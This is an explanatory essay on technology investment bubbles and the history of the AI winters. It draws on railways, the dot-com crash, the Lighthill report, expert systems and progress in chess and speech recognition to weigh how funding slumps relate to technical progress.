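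In the more recent *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) extended the industry analysis to 2024 and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938. They concluded that booms don't reliably predict crashes but do predict volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely. A forecast that mentions only the higher chance of a crash therefore omits the higher chance of large gains.

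### Perez's theory of frenzy and crash

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that crashes are a regular part of technological revolutions. She divides each revolution into two periods of roughly twenty to thirty years. During "installation", financiers back the new industries, early profits draw in more money, and investment becomes a frenzy in which share prices no longer reflect earnings. The crash that follows ruins many investors but leaves behind the infrastructure and people who know how to use it. After a turning point, in which governments often write new rules for finance, "deployment" begins and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

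Part of this mechanism is plausible, even if the timetable isn't. In *The Bubble Triangle*, Quinn and Turner argue that bubbles can fund projects that an efficient market would fund less, and they mention railways and fibre optics among the technologies associated with bubbles. Later users benefit from a canal or cable even if its builders went bankrupt.

As a forecasting rule, though, Perez's theory rests on five cases: early industrialisation from 1771, steam and railways from 1829, steel and electricity from 1875, cars and mass production from 1908, and information technology from 1971. Even if all five fit the theory and were a random sample, they would be compatible with the pattern holding as little as about 55% of the time. The sample was not random, because Perez chose the revolutions, their starting dates and the crashes that divide them already knowing how each revolution had turned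 out.

The cases also do not fit Perez's scheme neatly. Cars were already in wide use before the 1929 crash, which Perez assigns to the age of the car. Americans had registered about 23 million cars by then, in a country of some 30 million households. For information technology, Perez later described the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a "double bubble", which means one revolution can have two crashes almost a decade apart.

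A forecaster applying the theory to AI must also decide whether AI is a new revolution or a late stage of the one that began in 1971, and Perez's five cases are not enough to settle this. The theory predicts a frenzy and a crash if AI is a new revolution, but if AI belongs to the information technology revolution, the defining crash has already happened and AI is part of deployment.

### Railways in the 1840s

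British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. By 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Between 1845 and 1850, annual passenger journeys rose from a little over 30 million to around 70 million.

Investors lost money on a service whose use had doubled because the companies had built track even faster. The network grew from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to about 6,000 in 1850. Taking round figures,

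30 million journeys ÷ 2,400 miles = 12,500 journeys per mile in 1845

70 million journeys ÷ 6,000 miles ≈ 11,700 journeys per mile in 1850

Each mile of railway was expensive to build and carried slightly fewer passengers than before. Many of the new lines served smaller towns or competed with existing routes. An investor could have correctly forecast the growth in rail travel and still lost most of their money.

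Construction continued after share prices fell because investors had typically paid only a small deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments as the work went ahead. Spending on construction peaked at about £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices peaked, and had fallen by well over half by 1850. The economist Paul Krugman recounts that this fall in spending pushed the British economy into a nasty recession. But passengers now had a network more than twice as long as before the crash.

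### The internet and optical fibre around 2000

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, stood at 1,005 when the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by September 2002. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, that 77% fall erased $4.4 trillion of market value, and the index did not regain its peak, adjusted for inflation, until 2018. An index of 400 dot-com companies lost 80% in nine months.

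The online toy shop eToys was one of the companies that failed, closing in March 2001. It had been worth $7.7 billion, more than 250 times its annual sales of $30 million. But US online retail sales still rose, from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that American internet traffic quadrupled during the worst of the crash, from between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to between 80,000 and 140,000 two years later.

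Telecoms companies suffered anyway, partly because many in the industry had expected far more. A popular claim, repeated in a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce, was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. For most of the boom it was doubling about once a year. Over three years the two rates give

doubling every 100 days: 2^(1,095 ÷ 100) ≈ 2,000 times the traffic

doubling every year: 2^3 = 8 times the traffic

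Technical progress made the glut worse. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data, so existing cables could carry much more than their builders had planned. Shares in Corning, a leading maker of optical fibre, fell by about 99% from their peak, and American telecoms companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

Funk (2019) reports in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* that US venture capital investment did not pass its 2000 peak until 2018. Much of the new money went to internet services such as phone apps, while venture funding for fibre-optic communications and semiconductors fell sharply after 2002–03.

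Fibre research offers some evidence that crashes can slow technical progress. Laboratories raised the record for data sent through a single fibre from about 1 terabit per second in 1996 to nearly 11 in 2001. The record reached only 14 by 2006, then jumped to about 26 in 2007. Spending cuts probably contributed to the slowdown, but engineers had also filled most of the range of wavelengths that their amplifiers could handle, so it's hard to say how much the cuts mattered.

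### Prices, investment and technical progress

A crash in share prices, a fall in investment and a halt in technical progress are different events, and forecasters need a separate probability for each. Railway share prices fell two years before investment did, and fibre research slowed but did not stop.

Share prices can fall because a technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain how this could happen even if investors are rational. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by holding other shares. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, its risks spread across the economy, and investors demand a higher return for bearing them, which lowers share prices. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railroads from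 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. The result depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology at a fixed date. If firms can adopt it whenever it suits them, the model doesn't normally produce a bubble.

A crash can still do harm. After the London lighting bubble, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric light. Much of London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris already had it. But the damage was limited to adoption in Britain, and companies elsewhere kept developing the technology.

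A forecaster can connect the three events by multiplying probabilities:

P(crash leads to halt) = P(crash) × P(investment falls, given a crash) × P(progress halts, given both)

Suppose the chance of a crash is 54%, the rate Greenwood and colleagues found. If investment fell sharply after 60% of crashes, and progress halted after 20% of those falls, the chance of a halt by this route would be 0.54 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 6.5%. The 60% and 20% are invented for illustration, and no one has measured either across a large sample. Anyone who gives the same probability to an AI share crash and to a halt in AI progress implicitly sets both at 100%.

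The middle probability depends largely on who is paying. Railway companies needed instalments from shareholders, and many telecoms companies had borrowed heavily, so both had to cut back once investors and lenders lost confidence. A company that pays for research out of profits from another business can keep doing so through a crash if its managers want to. A government can cut research funding even without a crash.

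## Did the AI winters happen?

The second AI winter happened, at least in the United States and Britain, and by some measures it lasted more than twenty years rather than the usual estimate of six. The first is much more doubtful. In the 1970s some leading laboratories lost money and British officials lost confidence in AI, but the number of people interested in the field kept growing.

AI in these years depended more on governments than on shareholders. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, known at different times as ARPA and DARPA, supplied most American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. If the agency's priorities changed, the laboratories it paid for could lose their funding, whatever was happening elsewhere.

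### The case for a winter in the 1970s

The usual account begins with machine translation. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a panel, ALPAC, to review research on translating languages by computer. In 1966 the panel published a damning report, and American funding for the research largely ended. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) still lists this among the failures that led up to the first winter. But ALPAC was judging a single application, eight years before the winter supposedly began.

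The best-known episode was in Britain, where the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI from outside the field. He submitted his survey in 1972, and the council published it the next year with comments from other researchers, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill worked quickly. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an expenses estimate for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

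Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work: advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters; computer models of the brain and nervous system; and building robots that imitate human abilities, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain modelling. He thought the robot work had done much worse, and he doubted that AI was a single field without it.

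His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program has to choose among ten actions at every step. The number of sequences it might have to consider is

10^5 = 100,000 for five steps

10^10 = 10 billion for ten steps

A program that can search every possibility on a table of toy blocks will fail on a slightly larger problem unless someone gives it knowledge that narrows the search. On machine translation, Lighthill relied on ALPAC, the American review of 1966, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent findings that translation research had failed.

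It is also unclear how far the council had made up its mind beforehand. Lighthill described his survey as an independent view to help the council deal with a growing number of grant applications, and the Stanford researcher John McCarthy understood its purpose similarly in a hostile review. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council had a narrower aim and wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. Edinburgh had been pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. Agar's research in Lighthill's papers shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer".

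If Haigh is right, the survey is better evidence of a dispute with one laboratory than of a general loss of faith in AI. But Lighthill may have reached his view without outside influence. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and building robots to play with blocks did not meet that standard.

Lighthill's report seems to have had a large effect in Britain. An overview that accompanies the online copy describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) gives similar dates. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a research funding board, compared such boards to juries, whose members are often grateful when anyone offers a strong opinion. Most people had not read Lighthill's survey and knew only that it was unfavourable,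 so it did more damage than its text justified.

Lighthill remembered the aftermath differently. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie moved to the sidelines. But Lighthill was not a neutral witness, and that same year Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI there was flourishing less than he thought.

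In the United States, ARPA supported well-connected groups in the 1960s without formal competition. One large MIT programme, Project MAC, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh reports that in 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work that did not directly serve military needs. The Mansfield Amendment had already put a similar condition on the Defense Department's research budget for 1970.

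Because the restriction was in force by 1970, it can't have been a reaction to Lighthill. The law also covered military research in general, so a laboratory that lost money because of it would have suffered from a change in politics rather than from disappointment after an AI boom. According to an article in Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding because researchers had failed to deliver the thinking machines they had promised. Both causes may have contributed, but only the second fits the pattern that forecasters have in mind.

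At least one leading laboratory lost its funding for a major project even though the research was producing results. ARPA stopped funding the robot programme at SRI, a research institute in California, and the SRI researcher Peter Hart turned to a computer program that gave geological advice. The National Research Council considers the robot programme's advances in planning and machine vision real and lasting.

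### Haigh's case against it

Haigh looked beyond the famous laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society for computing specialists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. The yearly growth rates were roughly

1969–73: 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

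1973–78: (3,500 ÷ 1,241)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 23%

SIGART therefore grew slightly faster during the supposed winter than before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

Haigh also measures how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in print, using Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks phrases in a large collection of English texts. The phrase became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period that most histories describe as a golden age.

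There are other signs of growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. In 1978, an ACM working group recommended an AI elective for computer science degrees, and in 1979 AI researchers founded a national association.

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked at SRI and Stanford, goes further. In *Boomtimes*, a chapter of his history of the field, he describes the decade from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom (Nilsson, 2009). That decade covers nearly all of the supposed winter. He accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report created difficulties for basic research, but says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. Hart's move from robots to geology fits this account.

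Nilsson's testimony isn't entirely consistent. IEET's interview with him, *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'*, paraphrases him as saying that funding and research stalled in the late 1970s. His book deserves more weight than a paraphrase. An article in War on the Rocks also gives the book some support, describing AI as a key priority for the American defence community despite the setbacks of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1981 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, ranked AI second on its list of technologies that could make an order-of-magnitude difference to defence in the 1990s.

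### Does more interest rule out less money?

Haigh's figures are much stronger evidence against a fall in interest than against a fall in funding. A researcher who had just lost a grant could still pay the subscription to renew their SIGART membership. The phrase "artificial intelligence" could also have become more common because critics were writing about the field.

Membership growth also partly reflects the growth of computing. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year, which is not much below SIGART's 23%. The ACM's slower growth counts against this explanation, because a surge of new graduates should have enlarged the whole society. Given both comparisons, it is uncertain how much faster AI grew than the rest of computing.

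Haigh concedes that researchers at the most visible laboratories may have been suffering. He argues that their experience has had too much influence on the history because they and their former students were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Recollections of the 1970s would mention funding cuts at MIT far more often than a new AI course at a less famous university.

Hard times at the top are compatible with steady funding overall. As an invented example, suppose a country spends $10 million a year on AI, of which four laboratories receive $8 million. If their funding falls by 30% and everyone else's doubles, the total is

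$8 million × 0.7 + $2 million × 2 = $9.6 million

Researchers at the four laboratories would remember a disaster, even though total spending had barely changed.

Inflation complicates Nilsson's claim about overall funding. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a budget that stayed level in dollars would have lost around 40% of its purchasing power. We would need inflation-adjusted yearly spending figures for MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SRI to settle the matter, and membership lists can't replace them.

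Still, interest in AI rose in the 1970s, so the decade wasn't a winter for the whole field. But basic research did have a difficult decade in Britain and at some leading American laboratories.

### The expert-systems boom

The boom of the 1980s involved far more private money, and most of the excitement was about expert systems. To build one, a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists and wrote what they knew as if-then rules, which linked conditions to conclusions or actions. A separate program, the inference engine, looked for a rule that fitted the facts of a case, applied it, added the result to the facts, and then looked for further rules that now fitted.

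Suppose a customer orders a computer with two disk drives. Under one rule, the program might add a controller if the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it. If the cabinet then has no free slot, the program might apply a second rule and add a larger cabinet, then use a third to check the power supply. No single rule describes the finished computer, which results from applying the rules together.

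Other expert systems worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. Mycin, a program from Stanford, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections, and Defense Media Network reports that it was right in 69% of a set of test cases. When such a program made a mistake, the knowledge engineer could trace the chain of rules that led to it and ask the specialist which one to change.

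The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders for VAX computers into lists of compatible parts. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first release had 480 rules and that DEC put the savings from XCON and a related program at more than $40 million a year. Nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems cited it. Senator puts investment in the field at about $1 billion in 1985 alone, and Hart recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week.

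XCON also needed a great deal of maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Lam reported in 1990 that XCON and its companion XSEL were approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules and dealt with more than 30,000 hardware and software components. A new product could require new rules, each of which had to work alongside thousands of old ones.

DEC could afford this. If each of the 59 cost $150,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is only a guess, the bill would have been

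59 × $150,000 ≈ $8.9 million

or less than a quarter of the savings that DEC claimed. But few companies sold such complicated products in such numbers. A smaller firm might have needed ten specialists to save $1 million, and on the same assumption it would have lost money. Companies found that software meant to replace scarce experts obliged them to hire another kind of scarce expert, at wages that the boom had driven up.

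Companies that sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules, had a related problem because, as Senator explains, most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge that a shell lacked. Finished expert systems were also unreliable outside their narrow subject and could not learn. Many dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases didn't save doctors much time, because doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis.

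None of this was inevitable for ambitious new software. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a disputed idea, produced impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. But database companies such as Oracle thrived because their product became a standard way to store corporate data. An observer in 1983 would have had trouble telling the two technologies apart by how much excitement they generated.

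### Lisp machines, Japan and Strategic Computing

Three other ventures of the 1980s disappointed at around the same time, for different reasons. One was the Lisp machine, a workstation with a processor designed to run Lisp efficiently, the language most AI researchers used. Two companies with roots at MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold these machines, as did Texas Instruments. They could not keep up with the general-purpose workstations made by Sun and Apollo, which had many more customers. The archived encyclopedia article that gives the conventional dates for the winters puts the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987, while Nilsson describes a more gradual decline. It was mainly a failure of expensive hardware. Customers could run AI software on cheaper computers, so the fall in sales of Lisp machines exaggerates the fall in demand for AI.

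Japan's Fifth Generation project was far more ambitious. The government launched it in the early 1980s to build computers that reasoned with formal logic, used many processors at once and communicated in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher behind several early expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Other governments responded with their own programmes, including Alvey in Britain and ESPRIT in Europe.

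According to Lam, by the Fifth Generation project's conference in late 1988, most of its goals were clearly going to take far longer than planned, and some looked unattainable. Software for coordinating many processors was still primitive. Lam also suggested that logic programming might have been the wrong foundation.

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA began in 1983. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mostly needed faster computers. Work on speech recognition went well, but most of the other projects were disappointing, and budget cuts put the program under more pressure. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh quotes the historians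 Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote that the agency's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved on to high-performance computing for numerical problems.

### McDermott's worst case

Some researchers saw the danger while the boom was still growing. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He described a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people called the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

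| McDermott's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses when its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and turned to other computing research, though speech recognition progressed |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project missed its goals, but its research centre was still working steadily in 1990 |
| Every start-up fails | Sales and funding slumped, but Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999 |
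| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but established AI professors mostly stayed in the field |
| Researchers rename their projects | Some did |

McDermott had the general direction right, and he had identified the programmes whose failure would do the most damage. But Japan did not withdraw immediately and not every company failed, so Haigh is too generous when he writes that by the end of the decade McDermott's apocalypse was taking place "just as described".

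McDermott called the scenario unlikely and gave no probability, so this does not count as a successful forecast. But he did list events to watch for, which was probably more useful in 1984 than a general warning that booms end.

### How long did the second winter last?

The clearest measure of the fall is attendance at AI conferences. In *Between the Booms*, another of his columns for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance dropped sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Attendance therefore declined for about thirteen years and stayed below its peak for roughly 25.

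The longer figure is based on a harsh standard, because the peak included many people with only a brief interest in the field. By 1984 the main American conference had started to feel like a trade show, with companies recruiting anyone with a few months' experience of AI. By the same standard, the dot-com slump lasted until 2018, but nobody would say the internet was in a winter all that time.

Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robotics and computer vision. Anyone who went to several would be counted several times, which could make the recovery look earlier than it was. Growth after that was fast enough to leave little doubt about the recovery. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* found that attendance at large conferences rose by an average of 21% a year between 2011 and 2018,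 nearly a fourfold increase overall.

Printed mentions fell for even longer. The phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and both declined steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 mentions of AI were below a third of their peak and still falling, about a decade after conference attendance had begun to recover. Researchers' preference for other names, such as "machine learning", probably explains part of the difference.

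Haigh also points out that no one won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on AI between 1995 and 2010. This is poor evidence of a winter, because the previous gap between AI winners, from 1975 to 1994, included the entire expert-systems boom. The award committees were honouring work done many years earlier, so their choices can't show when the field's fortunes changed.

University teaching shows no sign of an AI winter. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that many established AI professors left for other areas. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society listed AI and robotics as one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though with only nine hours of lectures. The shortage of grants mainly hurt graduate students and junior researchers.

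Expert systems did not vanish from use overnight either. From 1989, an annual conference accepted only papers on AI applications already in use. Senator's counts add up to 21 of 73 titles containing the word "expert" (29%) in 1989–91 and 16 of 86 (19%) in 1992–96. Titles are a crude guide to what companies were doing, but this looks more like a gradual decline than a collapse.

None of these measures gives the conventional end date of 1993. We could date the end of a winter to when the decline stops or to when the field regains its earlier level. Attendance stopped falling in about 1999 and regained its earlier level in the early 2010s, while mentions had done neither by 2010. The year 1993 seems to mark the end of a run of bad news, such as the failure of the Lisp machine market and companies' growing resistance to new expert systems. Haigh's "two-decade slump" fits the measures of attention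 better, but it fits teaching badly, and it doesn't mean that AI techniques stopped advancing. Without a series of funding figures for the 1990s, it's hard to say when funding recovered.

The slump was also not worldwide. Haigh, citing research by Shin, notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most English-language histories treat AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project, so they would tend to miss such growth.

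Even the British evidence is mixed. An official review of Alvey's work on knowledge-based systems estimated that this work had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. Lam, who was generally sympathetic to Lighthill, wrote in 1990 that AI had "burgeoned" since the 1970s and worried that Britain and Japan were still spending too much on distant goals. Those gains were largely funded by money the government had committed before the bust, so the winter may simply have come later to Britain than to the United States.

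### Counting the winters

| Measure | 1970s | From the late 1980s | Winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the ACM's AI group | Nearly tripled in 1973–78 | Not comparable, because a new association replaced it | None in the 1970s |
| Printed mentions of AI | Rose | Fell for about twenty years, and still falling in 2010 | One |
| Conference attendance | No full series | Fell for about 13 years, and stayed below its peak for about 25 | One |
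| American funding | Cuts at some leading laboratories, but steady overall according to Nilsson | Fell, with no clear end date | One, or two for the laboratories that lost money |
| British official support | Weak for almost a decade | Rose under Alvey, then unclear | At least one |
| South Korean funding and publications | No figures | Rose into the early 1990s | None in this period |

The usual count of two AI winters comes from combining separate cases. The case for the first winter rests on British policy and a few American laboratories, while the case for the second rests on a much broader fall in attention, investment and grants. A forecaster who counts the first has accepted that a cut in one country or at a handful of institutions is enough to qualify as a winter. By that standard, the end of American funding for machine translation after 1966 would also qualify, and South Korea's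 growth would count as a case in which no winter came.

If a winter has to affect most of the field, there has been only one, which began in about 1987 and lasted at least until the late 1990s. Forecasters then have no interval from one winter to the next to work with, whereas the conventional dates provide a single interval of thirteen years.

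## Did AI stop improving when money and attention fell?

AI kept improving on the tasks that researchers measured. Chess programs on home computers gained about as much strength each year during the second winter as just before and after it. Speech recognition and neural networks went from research projects to commercial products between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. The evidence for the 1970s is thinner, and nearly all the measured tasks were narrow. Neural networks might have advanced sooner with more support, but their neglect began well before the second winter.

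### Chess

Chess has the best record because players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict how they will score against each other. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player can expect to win this share of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. A master has a rating of at least 2200, and a grandmaster about 2500.

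Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist writing for ChessBase, describes progress in computer chess as slow in the 1950s and 1960s and faster from 1970. MIT's MacHack was officially rated 1523 in the late 1960s. Schaeffer puts programs at roughly 1400 in 1970, when MacHack skipped the first American computer championship. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) puts the best programs at around 2000 in 1980. They therefore gained about 60 points a year from the 1970 field, or 37 a year from MacHack in 1967. Neither rate isolates 1974–1980, but if programs had stalled for much of that period, they would have had to improve extremely fast just before it.

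One advance of the 1970s was iterative deepening. A program using it searches every line of play one move ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. It uses the results of each round to decide which moves to try first in the next, and good ordering lets it skip many lines that can't affect its choice. Monty Newborn, who helped organise the 1970 championship, recalled that this took programs from a rating of roughly 1800 to almost master level in a year or two. The jump was probably smaller, given Grace's figure for 1980.

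Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that Belle and Cray Blitz were the first chess programs rated above 2200, in the early 1980s. By about 1988, Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament game and reached 2552, an average gain of 69 points a year since 1980. IBM then hired its developers, and their next machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Estimates of Deep Blue's rating range from about 2700 to 2850, so the best machines gained only 16 to 33 points a year after 1988.

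That slowdown coincides with the second winter, but it more likely happened because searching one move deeper adds fewer points once a program is already strong. The slowdown also reflects the work of a single team.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which covers programs that people could run at home, shows no such slowdown. The top rating rose by an average of 48 points a year in 1985–87, 52 in 1987–93 and 46 in 1993–97. These figures leave out a 196-point jump from 1984 to 1985, the list's first two years. The top rating stood still in 1986 and dipped slightly in 1991, but neither pause lasted more than a year. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, found no sudden jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018.

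Ratings from a few games are unreliable, so Regan also judged programs by comparing their moves with those of a much stronger program. On this measure, the best machines' ratings rose from 2120 in 1978 to 2850 in 1997, or 38 points a year. But the 1978 figure could be off by 490 points and the 1997 figure by 190. Combining the two errors gives a range of about 11 to 66 points a year. This rules out a standstill over the whole period, but not a pause within it.

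A simple extrapolation predicted progress in computer chess well. Before Deep Blue played Kasparov, L. Stephen Coles estimated in *Computer Chess* (Dr. Dobb's) that computers were gaining 40 rating points a year and the best humans two. His trend lines crossed in 1997, at a rating of about 2820. Experts who studied the machines more closely did no better. In 1990 one group concluded that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while Deep Thought's developers projected a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's strength fell between those two forecasts.

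### Other algorithms

Grace also looked for progress in Go, factoring, physics simulation, logic problems, industrial planning and machine learning. Only some of these are AI, and few of the records go back to the 1970s.

| Task and measure | 1974–80 | 1987–93 | After 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, by the handicap a program needs | No data | A little under one stone a year from the late 1980s, unevenly | About one stone a year |
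| Factoring, by digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 a year from the 1970s onwards, with no separate rate | Same long-run average | Same long-run average |
| One production-planning problem, by speed | No data | Twice as fast each year from 1988 | Twice as fast each year, or slightly better, until 2003 |
| Parsing sentences, by accuracy | No tests on real text | 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 | 92% in 2005 |

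Parsing accuracy seems to have risen fastest in the middle of the second winter. However, the figures come from different tests, and accuracy usually rises more slowly as it nears 100%, so the later slowdown is weak evidence of how funding affected progress.

A bigger problem is how the examples were selected. One logic problem took a program half an hour to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, but a researcher had picked it to show how fast the field was moving. In competitions held from 2007 to 2011, which give a fairer sample, programs improved by 5–15% a year. The planning problem in the table was probably another favourable choice. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, warned that much of the earlier evidence on algorithms came from inadequate data or narrow problems. Grace's records are enough to reject a general halt around 1990, but outside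 chess they provide almost no evidence about the first winter.

### The computation used in training

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train notable systems that learn from data. From 1952 to 2010 the number doubled every 21.3 months, rising from about 30,000 to 200 trillion. The research group Epoch AI now maintains the series.

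This looks like steady growth through both winters, but the trend rests on only 19 systems. That is one every three years, or about two in each six-year winter. At the average rate, training computation would have grown over six years by a factor of

2^(72 months ÷ 21.3 months) ≈ 10

Two scattered data points can't show whether training computation grew tenfold in a particular winter or not at all. The series also leaves out the expert systems behind the 1980s boom, because they needed no training. And computation is only an input, whereas forecasters of capability need to know what a system could do.

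### Speech recognition

Many researchers in the 1970s thought that a computer would need to understand language before it could transcribe speech. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM treated transcription as a problem of probability instead. Given a recorded sound A, its program looked for the sequence of words W that maximised

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so the first term can't separate them, but the second can, because "two tickets" is far more common than "too tickets". IBM's program estimated such probabilities from large amounts of text using a hidden Markov model, which tracks how likely one word is to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting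 an antitrust case.

Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar statistical methods to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking produced usable transcriptions of continuous speech on ordinary personal computers.

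A rough calculation shows how far the technology had to go. If "overnight" meant ten hours and a sentence lasted five seconds, the 1984 system was

36,000 seconds ÷ 5 seconds = 7,200 times

too slow for live dictation. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become 2^7, or 128, times faster by 1998. On these guesses, the remaining factor of about 56 had to come from better software or from running the software on a more suitable machine. Cheaper hardware was essential, but it probably wasn't enough.

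Most of this progress happened during the second winter. IBM paid for the early work because it hoped speech recognition would help sell mainframes, a reason that didn't depend on faith in expert systems.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight that sets how strongly one affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed the limit, but researchers then needed a way to tell which weights had caused a mistake.

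In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented an answer in the journal *Nature*. Their method, backpropagation, runs an example through the network and measures the error E in the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight w would change the error. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η × (change in E per unit change in w)

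Here η is a small number that sets the step size. If raising a weight by one unit would raise the error by 0.5, and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05. Training repeats this over many examples.

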